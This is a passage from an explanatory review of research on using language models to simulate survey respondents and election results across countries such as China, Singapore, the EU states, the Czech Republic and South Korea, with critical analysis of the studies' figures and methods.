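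But the two American figures come from other surveys with other questions, and they cannot isolate the effect of the regime either. As with the United States and Germany, two countries are too few to separate the possible causes. Testing the claim would require several countries of each type, with the same questions and persona items in all of them. Some of the countries should share a language, as Taiwan and mainland China largely do.

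### How candidly people in China answer

An agreement score treats survey answers as the truth, but in China some may be insincere. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, describes respondents who may fear that the government can see their answers, and others who treat a survey like a school exam and look for the correct answer. He and a colleague estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes towards the regime in surveys. They did not find unusually high refusal rates in many other authoritarian countries, which is another reason not to treat China as representative of them all.

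Political scientists estimate the size of the problem with list experiments. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018. Some respondents saw a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police, and reported only how many they trusted. Others got the same list with the central government added. Nobody could tell which items a respondent trusted, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who trust the central government. By this method, 76.7% trusted it, compared with 90.4% when asked directly.

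The gap depends on the question and the survey. It was 5.3 points for local government and 22.6 points for the removal of the presidential term limit, which had happened weeks before the survey began. Nicholson and Huang review earlier estimates for the central government or national leaders, which range from 4 points in a face-to-face national survey to 28 points in an online one. Truex thinks that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the Communist Party, but that the Party still has broad support.

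Insincere answers can lower a simulation score, but they cannot explain most of the shortfall on questions such as the minimum wage, which few people have reason to lie about. If 14% of respondents hid their real view on a yes-or-no question, about the gap that Nicholson and Huang found for the central government, a model that predicted everyone's private opinion correctly would still match 86% of the recorded answers. If 28% hid their view, it would match 72%. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from random guessing.

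Zuobiao's respondents may also be more candid than most. Pan and Xu argue that people who seek out a survey are less inclined to give answers just to look good. Truex reports that Chinese people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s skip sensitive questions about as often as people in Western democracies do. Zuobiao largely failed to reach the groups most likely to avoid such questions, including older, rural and less educated people, which would partly explain its respondents' greater candour.

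The concern is more serious for questions about the leadership or the political system. A high agreement score on these questions would show that a model can reproduce what people are willing to say in a survey, which may not be what they think.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and two American models

If English training text and Western developers were the main problem, a model developed in China should simulate Chinese respondents more accurately. Qi, Huang and colleagues compared V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with Qwen2.5 from China's Alibaba, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. They left R1 out of the main comparison because it so often failed to give a usable answer.

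On most topics, the other four models performed about equally well. DeepSeek-V3 led by 0.01 on the Chinese statements about foreign aid and art. The models differed clearly on only two questions: abortion in the United States and medical care for the rich (labeled "capitalism" in the study) in China. The table gives the agreement scores for both. Some of the overall scores are calculated from the scores for groups.

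| Question and group | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US, abortion: all** | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Democrats | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Republicans | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Independents | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| **China, capitalism: all** | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Low income | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Medium income | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
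| High income | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The American scores are poor. GPT-4o was right about only 22% of Democrats, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, even though it was given each respondent's party and ideology and worked in English. It simulated Democrats as less liberal on abortion than they are. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did well on Democrats and badly on Republicans, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 did the opposite, so which party was harder to simulate depended on the model.

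The models' advantage in simulating Americans on abortion over Chinese respondents on capitalism disappears after adjusting for the number of answer options. The four models average 0.45 on the abortion question and 0.38 on the capitalism question, but random picks would score 0.33 and 0.25. In both countries, the models covered 17% of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score. These are the two questions on which the models differed most, so they may not be typical.

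Qwen2.5's high score on capitalism is not good evidence in favour of Chinese models, because Qwen2.5 gave the same answer for all but one of the 878 low-income personas (99.89%). About 55% of these respondents happened to have chosen that answer. Qwen2.5 barely distinguished between people in this group, and its kappa would be about zero. Qi, Huang and colleagues point this out and do not count the result as better representation.

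The other three models were right about only 11% to 14% of the low-income respondents, well below the 25% expected from random picks. Scores that low mean that the models repeatedly made the same wrong assumption. A model told that someone in China has a low income may answer as a poor worker would, but many of these respondents were probably students or recent graduates, given how the site spread. Only 338 of the 2,000 respondents had no degree, so at least 540 of the 878 with low incomes had one. If the models did assume poor workers, some of the error comes from who took the survey and how little the persona includes about them.

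The study also attributes DeepSeek-V3's low score partly to its results for people without a college degree, but this finding is doubtful. DeepSeek-V3's two education scores are identical to Llama 3.3's to four decimal places, and they imply an overall score of 0.32, which is Llama's score rather than DeepSeek's 0.36. DeepSeek's income scores are consistent with its overall score.

### Do Chinese models simulate Chinese respondents better?

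The 2025 comparison shows little sign of a home advantage on political attitudes. Prompts in Chinese did not consistently help either. They raised most models' scores on capitalism and raised the scores of Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o on the statement about art, but they made little difference to DeepSeek-V3 on most topics. Chinese prompts should have helped more if the problem were mainly that models misunderstand English prompts about China.

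Several later tests of Chinese models use questions about moral and cultural values, so they bear on political attitudes only indirectly. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One contained 19 World Values Survey (WVS) questions on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, their similarity to Americans averaged 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical pattern of answers. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Prompting in the respondents' language raised similarity by about 0.04, as did telling the model that it was a Chinese or American national. The team chose moral questions partly because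 some other questions, including those on political regimes, had no answers from China.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tested six ways of prompting DeepSeek-V3, varying the language and the nationality the model was told to adopt. With all six, the model's cultural values were closer to those of the United States than to China's. However, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen's values closely matched China's on every dimension it measured, though DeepSeek's did not.

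None of those three studies simulated individual survey respondents. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) came closer, using personas that gave country, sex, age group and education. It asked three models to rate how important God is in each persona's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the WVS, 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. The largest error for any model in any country came from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, whose answers for Chinese personas were off by an average of almost four points. One question put to a small model is limited evidence, but it shows that a model from a Chinese developer can badly underestimate how secular China is.

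A model's Chinese origin may show more clearly in the questions it does not answer. According to *Echoes of Power* (2025), DeepSeek blocks certain questions, such as whether Taiwan belongs to China and whether China is a democracy. In the simulation study, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave an official statement instead of a respondent's answer. When asked whether the state has an obligation to give foreign aid, it praised the Communist Party and the socialist system without choosing an option.

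Censorship was only one of R1's problems. It gave invalid answers in 48% of the Chinese simulations and 57% of the American ones, including 99.6% of the American simulations on abortion. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on the American questions it often ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

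## Surveys of values in six countries and in dozens

In the studies described so far, American and Chinese respondents answered different questionnaires, so comparing them fairly was almost impossible. The World Values Survey (WVS) partly solves this problem by asking people in dozens of countries the same questions. Some researchers build personas from its individual respondents and score each answer, as in the vote studies. Others compare a model's answers with the overall results for each country.

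### GPT-3.5-Turbo in six countries

Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, simulated respondents in the United States, Sweden, Singapore, Brazil, Japan and South Africa. They used answers to one question from the 2010 to 2014 World Values Survey: whether priority should go to protecting the environment, to economic growth, or to neither. Because the options are the same in every country, the number of parties in a country cannot distort the scores as it does in studies of voting.

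Qu and Wang gave GPT-3.5-Turbo personas that listed each respondent's sex, age, ethnicity, education and social class, along with five facts about the respondent's attitude to the environment, such as donations to ecological groups. Without those five facts, kappa for Americans was zero in a two-option version of the test. They told the model to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer and not to give politically correct answers. They wrote the prompts in Swedish, Portuguese and Japanese for Sweden, Brazil and Japan, and in English for the other three countries. They ran every persona 100 times and averaged the results.

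| Country | Kappa | Western | Developed | English-speaking | Year of survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.239 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2011 |
| Sweden | about 0.19 | Yes | Yes | No | 2011 |
| Singapore | about 0.05 | No | Yes | Yes | 2012 |
| Brazil | about 0.04 | No | No | No | 2014 |
| Japan | 0.024 | No | Yes | No | 2010 |
| South Africa | 0.006 | No | No | Yes | 2013 |

The labels in the middle columns are Qu and Wang's own. The kappas for Sweden, Singapore and Brazil are approximations derived from the correlations that they report between the labels and accuracy. (The same correlations allow a second solution, with Singapore and Brazil slightly below zero, but it does not fit the order in which Qu and Wang list the countries.)

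Even the American score is modest, at about a third of GPT-3's kappas for American votes, though Qu and Wang call it reasonably good. In Japan and South Africa, GPT-3.5-Turbo barely distinguished people who would choose the environment from those who would choose growth.

### What the six countries say about English

Qu and Wang calculated how strongly each label correlates with kappa, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.971 for Western culture, 0.557 for economic development and 0.101 for English. Their abstract nevertheless states that models perform better in "Western, English-speaking, and developed nations".

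Their data barely support the English part of that claim. The three English-speaking countries have an average kappa of about 0.10, and the other three about 0.08. Without the United States, the English-speaking average drops to 0.03, and the correlation between English and accuracy becomes negative, at about −0.4. South Africa, which counts as English-speaking, scored lowest. Sweden came close to the United States, although only about ten million people speak Swedish and the prompts were in Swedish.

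The label arguably suits South Africa badly. Most South Africans speak Zulu, Xhosa or another African language at home, so English text on the internet may contain little about how they live and think. Qu and Wang similarly argue that people in richer countries have better internet access and write more of the text that models learn from. That is plausible, but it would apply to Swedes as much as to Americans.

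The correlation with Western culture looks much stronger, but six countries are too few to support much of a conclusion. There are 15 ways to pick two countries out of six, so a label assigned to two at random would match the two best-simulated countries about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The two countries labeled Western, the United States and Sweden, are also the only two surveyed in 2011. Being surveyed in 2011 therefore has exactly the same correlation with accuracy, 0.971, though nobody would consider it a cause.

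The result also depends on debatable coding. Qu and Wang classify Brazil as non-Western, and counting it as Western would lower the correlation to about 0.71. Their original correlation also falls, to 0.789, when they replace kappa with the agreement score.

Culture and wealth also overlap, because the sample contains no developing Western country. Among the four non-Western countries, the two developed ones average about 0.04 and the two developing ones about 0.02, so most of the apparent effect of wealth comes from including the United States and Sweden in the developed group. Running each persona 100 times evens out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't solve these problems because there are still only six countries.

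As with German votes, training text may not explain the whole gap. The five environmental facts in each persona may predict the answer better in the United States and Sweden, where the environment may be a more settled political issue. A regression on each country's real answers would help to check this.

### The views a model expresses by default

Studies of many countries often mix two questions: whose views a model expresses when the prompt describes nobody in particular, and how well it simulates a population that the prompt names. A model could express very American views by default and still accurately describe what Egyptians think, as a well-read American might. Only the ability to simulate a named population matters for silicon samples.

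Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave a model from Anthropic 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options with the share of people in each country who chose each option. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in the named country.

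The model's default answers sometimes differed widely even from those of the population they resembled most. By default, the model assigned a probability of about 1% to preferring a strong economy over a good democracy, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. It assigned less than 1% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which around 31% of both Americans and Russians hold. When told to answer as a Russian, it raised this probability to 74%, which moved toward a stereotype and far exceeded the actual Russian share.

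Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They used ten questions that political scientists combine into a map of the world's values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression and tolerance. Each country and each model is one point on the map, and the researchers measured how far apart the points were. They used ten wordings of the prompt for every model except GPT-3.

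All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but English was not the common factor. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, and GPT-3.5-Turbo to Sweden, Norway and Denmark. Ghana, where English is the official language, was among the three countries furthest from both.

Next, Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country. This reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the real values from 2.42 to 1.57. The answers moved closer to the real values for 71% of the countries, but much further away for some of the others.

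| Country | GPT-4o's distance by default | Distance when told to answer as someone from there |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |

The closeness of a model's default answers to a country's is a poor guide to how accurate silicon samples of that country will be. GPT-4o simulated Finns badly even though its default answers almost exactly matched theirs, and it simulated Jordanians well despite its default answers being further from Jordan's than from any other country's. The model may have exaggerated whatever it associates with Finland, as it did with Russia, but distances alone do not show in which direction its answers moved.

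These tests compare whole countries on ten questions, so they do not show whether a model can capture differences between individuals within a country, such as between two Jordanians. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models with freely available weights and to automatically optimised prompts, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) applies it to newer systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

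### Sixty-six countries and 144 questions

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ran a much broader test, using the 2017 to 2022 WVS answers from 66 countries and territories. They kept 144 of the questionnaire's 259 questions, leaving out those about facts or personal experience, among others. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-R1. Each model estimated what percentage of people would choose each option, rather than simulating people one at a time. They gave each model five made-up examples to show the format.

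Liu and colleagues scored the match between a model and a country as

$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W_q}{N_q-1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ is the number of options for question $q$, and $W_q$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's percentages and the country's. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.90 means that the model's percentages are off by 10 points.

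GPT-5 had the highest average across all countries, at 0.862. For DeepSeek-R1, whose results Liu and colleagues present in most detail, the best-matched countries were the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), followed by Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) scored lowest, just below Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China. On a yes-or-no question, these scores correspond to an error of about 10 percentage points for the United States and 21 for Egypt. The best-matched countries were similar for the other models, and changing the order of the options or the examples had little effect on the ranking.

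Liu and colleagues suggest that models match the United States, Canada and Chile well because the internet contains so much English and Spanish. They acknowledge that Slovakia and Mongolia do not fit this explanation. Far fewer websites are in Slovak than in German, yet DeepSeek-R1 matched Slovakia better than Germany, where it scored 0.854.

Several of these countries may score well simply because their answers are close to the worldwide average. The prompt named no country and asked for the model's understanding of "how humans may respond". A model that did this perfectly would give the average of all humanity, and would best match the countries nearest that average. Liu and colleagues checked this by scoring the worldwide average against each country in the same way, and found that it matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Chile's high score is therefore not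 evidence that the model has learned anything specific about Chileans, or that Spanish gives a country an advantage.

DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the worldwide average for the United States and beat it for some other developed countries. It matched answers from Northern Ireland well, even though they differ from those of most countries. Some rich countries, including English-speaking ones, therefore do have an advantage, but it is smaller than it appears in the raw ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and the multilingual model Aya 23 did not beat the worldwide average for any country.

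On 75 questions that the WVS has repeated since 2005, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the most recent answers more closely than earlier ones. Liu and colleagues made this comparison only for selected countries, but it suggests that models will match slightly less well in studies that rely on older surveys, such as Qu and Wang's.

### Naming the country and translating the prompt

Liu and colleagues also tested simulation directly by telling the models to answer as people from each of ten countries. They ran each prompt in English and in the language of the local questionnaire. They chose only countries where the WVS had used a single language, so that the local-language prompts matched the language in which people had answered. A longer version of the paper, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), gives the results for countries other than China and Germany.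 The table shows average scores across the eight models for all ten countries except Russia.

| Country | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
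| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

Translating the prompt helped in over 82% of the 240 comparisons, some of which used a third set of prompts that gave the models a few real survey results. For China and Germany, translating the prompt raised the score by about as much as naming the country did, and doing both raised it by nearly the sum of the two.

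The gains from translation were small in the three Spanish-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues think that a Spanish prompt pulls the models towards the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why South Korea's gain was also only 0.005 once the prompt named the country, since few countries speak Korean. Chile also had less room to improve than the rest.

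These results appear to contradict those of Durmus and colleagues, who translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and found that the answers did not become most similar to those of speakers of those languages. But Liu and colleagues applied a different standard. They tested whether the score for a country went up, which can happen while the model's answers remain closer to those of people in the United States. They also used newer models, percentages stated by the models instead of word probabilities, and the WVS's own translations of the questions.

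Old and new models differ in a way the averages don't show. With English prompts that named no country, GPT-5 scored 0.905 for Chile and 0.835 for China. Naming the country in the English prompt raised these scores to 0.915 and 0.895, narrowing the gap from 0.07 to 0.02. Also writing the prompt in Chinese raised China's score by only another 0.003, and a German prompt did not raise Germany's. Translation still raised GPT-5's scores for Japan and Vietnam by more than 0.02, but slightly lowered them for Brazil, Argentina and Chile.

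Much of China's low ranking therefore reflects GPT-5's answers to prompts that don't mention China. Vietnam's low score is harder to explain this way, because GPT-5 scored 0.854 there, the lowest of the countries in this test, even when the prompt named the country and was written in Vietnamese. The test included no English-speaking country, so the results cannot show how much of an advantage Americans keep when prompts name the population being simulated.

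### Individual answers in more than 30 countries

Matching a country's percentages is easier than predicting what each person says. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries the harder task with the International Social Survey Programme, which covers subjects such as religion, inequality, health care and national identity. The full dataset has 481,629 respondents from more than 30 countries. The main tests used 500 respondents for each of ten subjects, and the models were given personas built from over 40 kinds of background information, including occupation, income, religion and political orientation.

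The 14 models in the main results got between 33% and 39% of the answers right, compared with 22% for random guessing. The best model covered only about a fifth of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. Larger models did slightly better. Qwen2.5 scored 37.2% with 72 billion parameters and 33.4% with 7 billion. Letting a model reason before answering added less than one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues compared continents on religion and social inequality. The models were generally less accurate for African respondents than for those in Europe, North America and Oceania. The European result counts against an explanation based on English, since most Europeans answered in other languages. But continents combine very different countries, and Africans' answers may also be harder to predict from the personas, regardless of the training text.

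### Singapore, where English is widespread

Singapore is a better test of how much English helps outside the West. It is a rich country where schools teach in English, though the population is mostly of Chinese descent, with large Malay and Indian minorities. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4, a far newer model than Qu and Wang's, to simulate all 2,012 Singaporean respondents in the latest WVS data. Each persona contained 14 background facts, including the language spoken at home, but no political attitudes. The model answered 8 questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified.

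Only about 40% of GPT-5.4's answers matched the real respondent's. Random guessing would match 33% on the immigration questions, which have three options, and 10% on the moral questions, which have ten. But real answers to many of the moral questions cluster at "never justifiable", so a model can score well on those by choosing that answer every time.

GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans often agreed with one another more than real Singaporeans did. Practically every persona called benefits fraud never justifiable, so the simulated average was 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the real average was 2.51. Nearly all the personas also agreed that immigrants fill important job vacancies, while real Singaporeans were divided. Over all 27 questions, the simulated averages were off by 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) when all the questions were in one prompt,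 and by 0.40 when they were asked in small batches.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used the same survey but gave GPT-4.1 an easier task, naming the most common answer within a group, such as Chinese Buddhists. It was right 57.4% of the time. Both studies show that simulations can be inaccurate even when the model is recent and English is widely spoken in the country. Neither study simulated Americans on the same questions, so they don't show how much less accurate simulations of Singaporeans are than simulations of Americans.

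The errors in Singapore also suggest that a model's default views can persist when it plays a persona. GPT-5.4's Singaporean personas were more accepting of divorce than real Singaporeans (6.0 or more against 4.1 on the ten-point scale) and more accepting of homosexuality. Tao and colleagues found that GPT models lean the same way by default. The personas were also stricter than real people about fraud, theft and tax evasion, which might also be a default in a model trained to discourage wrongdoing. Asking GPT-5.4 the same 27 questions without a persona would show whether these errors come from its defaults or from a mistaken picture of Singapore.

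## Simulated elections checked against official results

Election results record how people voted, which may differ from what they were willing to tell a survey interviewer. Because ballots are secret and officials publish only totals, comparing a simulation with an official result tests only how accurately it predicts those totals.

### Twenty-seven countries in June 2024

The broadest such test is von der Heyde and colleagues' study of the 2024 European Parliament elections. According to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024), they ran it before the voting, so the model could not have learned the results from its training text. Their Eurobarometer respondents had answered in May and June 2023, a year before the election. Each persona included age, gender, education, occupation, social class and type of area, along with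 interest in politics, left-right position, trust in the European Union, and whether the EU should take more decisions. It did not include party identification, the most useful item in the American and German studies.

OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo received the year, the country and a list of the parties competing there, and had to answer whether the person would vote and for whom. With the full personas and English prompts, the model predicted an average turnout of 83%, while the actual average was 49%. It put the right party first in 11 of the 27 countries, and on average placed only 8% of a country's parties in the right rank. The vote-share error was between 7 and 15 percentage points. With nine parties on the ballot, this means that about 32% to 68% of the votes are assigned to the wrong party.

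Predictions of both turnout and party shares were better for Western countries with widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Part of the turnout gap arose because simulated turnout varied less between countries than real turnout did, and real turnout was low in much of Eastern Europe. Compulsory voting made no difference to simulated turnout. A model that ignored the country and predicted 83% everywhere would have been 6 points off in Belgium, where voting is compulsory and about 89% voted, and 62 points off in Croatia, where about 21% did.

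That does not explain the errors in party shares. A shortage of text about these countries might explain them, as might parties that often split, merge or change their names. Von der Heyde and colleagues recommend that future forecasts take account of electoral rules, the number of parties, strategic voting and how much support shifts between elections, but they did not measure the effect of each. Models matched Slovakia well in the surveys of values, probably because its answers are close to the worldwide average, but support for Slovak parties has no worldwide average that models could use.

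Von der Heyde and colleagues also translated the prompts into German, French, Polish, Swedish and Slovak. Turnout predictions generally got worse, except in Poland, where they were equally bad in English and Polish. English prompts gave better predictions of party shares in Germany and Sweden but slightly worse ones in France and Poland. Because the comparison changes only the language of the prompt, it can't show whether a shortage of Polish training text explains the poor predictions for Poland.

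Removing the four attitudes made the predictions worse in every language. Meta's Llama 3.1 showed much the same pattern as GPT-4-Turbo, but its predicted turnout was even higher and more of its answers were missing. Mistral 7B, a small French model, could not do the task, and some of its replies were only statements that the choice was hard to predict.

The errors were also larger for parties outside the green and left-wing camps, and in Germany the model underestimated the far-right vote, as GPT-3.5 had for 2017. The German prompt included the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), which was founded only in January 2024, so the model's training text cannot have contained much about who votes for it.

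### What Ireland and Malta could show

Ireland is the most useful of the 27 countries for separating the effects of language and party system, because most of its people speak English and several parties win substantial shares of the vote. Von der Heyde and colleagues studied six of the countries more closely, and Ireland was the only one of the six that needed no translated prompt. It should be among the best-simulated countries if plenty of English text is enough, but its errors should look more like those of Germany or Sweden if a multi-party system is the main obstacle.

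When von der Heyde presented the results in March 2025, she compared Western with Eastern Europe and did not discuss Ireland separately. She described an advantage for Western countries with dominant languages, but Germany and France share it, so it does not show whether English itself makes simulations more accurate.

A low Irish score would be hard to interpret. Ireland uses the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and can support several parties. Independents also did well there in 2024, according to transform network, a left-wing European organisation, and a persona's left-right position is a weak guide to whether that person will back a local independent. In addition, only a tiny part of all English text is about Irish politics. A high score would be more informative, since it would show that a model can handle a multi-party contest when the language is English.

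Malta is close to the opposite case, because two parties take nearly all the votes in its national elections and most people speak Maltese at home, although English is also an official language. With 27 countries, researchers could estimate how error varies with language, turnout and the number of parties at the same time, but only roughly, because Slavic languages, low turnout and young parties tend to occur together.

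### The Czech result that GPT-4.1 already knew

The Czech Republic belongs to the Slavic-speaking group that GPT-4-Turbo simulated worst. Yet *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* reports a vote-share error of around 2.5 points for its best simulations of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. The prompts were in Czech, and the personas came from 3,880 respondents to a survey designed to represent Czech adults. Each persona included ten items, including age, education, district, income and interest in politics, but not party identification or ideology.

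Instead of asking for one party, the researchers had four OpenAI models give each persona a probability of voting and a probability for each of nine options. They then calculated the share of party $p$ as

$$\hat V_p=\frac{\sum_i P(p\mid i)\,P(\text{voted}\mid i)}{\sum_q\sum_i P(q\mid i)\,P(\text{voted}\mid i)}$$

where $i$ runs over the personas and $q$ over the parties. A persona with a 30% chance of voting counts half as much as one with a 60% chance, and it can divide its vote among several parties. For comparison, giving all nine options an equal share would have produced an error of about 8 points, so 2.5 points is a large improvement on knowing nothing.

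However, the models' training data included the election result. The election took place in October 2021, and OpenAI's training text ran to October 2023 for GPT-4o and June 2024 for GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the outcome directly, without a persona, its answer was within 0.5 points of the official result on average. They acknowledge that the simulation did not always predict the national total better than this kind of recall.

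A model can match a past election result by recalling it, which doesn't show that it can forecast a result nobody has published yet. If a model gave all 3,880 personas the same probabilities, copied from the published national result, the simulated total would be almost perfect. But the model would have ignored the personas and might be useless at the next election. A model can also recall differences between groups, because post-election articles describe how the young, the old and graduates voted.

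In the Czech simulation, the models' predictions varied between personas in ways that fit how Czech voters divide and switch between parties. Across personas, GPT-4o's probabilities for the two centre and centre-right opposition coalitions, SPOLU and the Pirates with Mayors, had a correlation of 0.76, while its probabilities for the Pirates with Mayors and the populist ANO had a correlation of −0.81. Neither pattern would appear if every persona had received the same answer. The researchers say the models recovered this structure without access to electoral statistics. The prompts contained none, but the training text almost certainly did.

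Even for a past election, the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, greatly underestimated turnout. It gave 61% of the personas no chance of voting, while about 65% of Czechs voted. GPT-4-Turbo made the opposite error in the European study, where it overestimated turnout.

Recall may explain why the Czech simulation succeeded and the European one failed, but the studies also differ in how they turned answers into totals. Von der Heyde and colleagues asked for a single party per persona. Counting these best guesses instead of averaging probabilities can inflate large parties and wipe out small ones, even if the model's underlying probabilities are correct. National elections also get far more coverage and have higher turnout than European ones.

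The Czech Republic held another parliamentary election in October 2025, after the training text of all four models ends. Running both methods on that election, with the same model and personas, would show how much of the Czech success depends on recall and how much on using probabilities. Models may also contain information that does not appear in their answers. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) predicted votes in six national elections from the internal signals of seven models, and found that this sometimes worked better than using their output.

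### Moderate voters in South Korea

Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, simulated three presidential elections, two parliamentary elections and one set of local elections held in Korea between 2017 and 2025. Because the method, language and country stayed the same, elections with different numbers of serious candidates can be compared. Kang created 5,000 personas from census records and used survey data to make 26% of them conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive. The prompts were in Korean and described the candidates and the political situation. Most of the results come from Qwen3-30B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, but he also tested LG's Korean model EXAONE 4.0, Llama 3.1 and a small DeepSeek model.

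In Kang's first version, 97% of the moderates voted for progressive candidates. He then rewrote the prompt, telling the model that moderates had voted for both camps in the past and were about equally likely to choose either, and that it should judge as a Korean voter and not as an AI. Kang later compared this full prompt with a bare one on two models and five elections. On average, 82% of moderates voted progressive with the bare prompt and 59% with the full one, and the vote-share error fell from 36.8 to 7.1 points. Both prompts produced the correct winner in 7 of 10 cases. The bare prompt did as well as the full one on this measure because it predicted progressive landslides and progressives often won.

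The new instructions also give the model much of the answer. If conservatives and progressives are equal in number and moderates split evenly, the two main candidates will tie. The table compares Qwen3's error in the presidential elections with the error from giving each of those two candidates 50%, calculated from the official results that Kang reports.

| Election | Qwen3's vote-share error | Error of an even split |
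|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13.3 points | 13.9 points |
| 2022 | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 2025 | 7.1 points | 4.7 points |

The 2025 figures cover only the two main candidates, because Kang left the third out of that simulation. The 2022 result is less impressive than it looks, because Yoon Suk Yeol won by just 0.73 points and a simulation built to produce a tie will do well in any election that close. Qwen3 did name the right winner all three times, which an even split cannot do. It may have recalled the 2017 and 2022 winners from its training data. It could not have recalled the 2025 winner, because Alibaba released it a few weeks before the June election, but a progressive victory was widely expected after parliament impeached Yoon and the constitutional court removed him.

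Large regional errors also partly cancel out in the national totals. South Korea's south-west votes heavily for the Democratic Party and its south-east for conservatives. In the parliamentary simulations, the four models on average underestimated the winning party by about 30 points in South Jeolla, in the south-west, and by more than 25 in Daegu, in the south-east.

Qwen3 predicted the wrong winner in both parliamentary elections when the personas chose between parties with no named candidates. Kang then repeated the 2024 simulation and had each persona choose between the actual candidates in its district. This time Qwen3 predicted 165 of 244 districts correctly and got the overall winner right, but it greatly underestimated the margin. It put the Democrats ahead of the conservatives by 124 seats to 118, while the actual result in these districts was 155 to 86.

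### The candidate who almost vanished

Five candidates won substantial shares in South Korea's 2017 presidential election. The centrist Ahn Cheol-soo got 21.4% of the vote, but only 0.9% in Qwen3's simulation. Moon Jae-in, the progressive winner, got 41.1% in the election and 71.3% in the simulation. The top two candidates in the simulation together got nearly 99% of the vote, compared with 65% in the real election.

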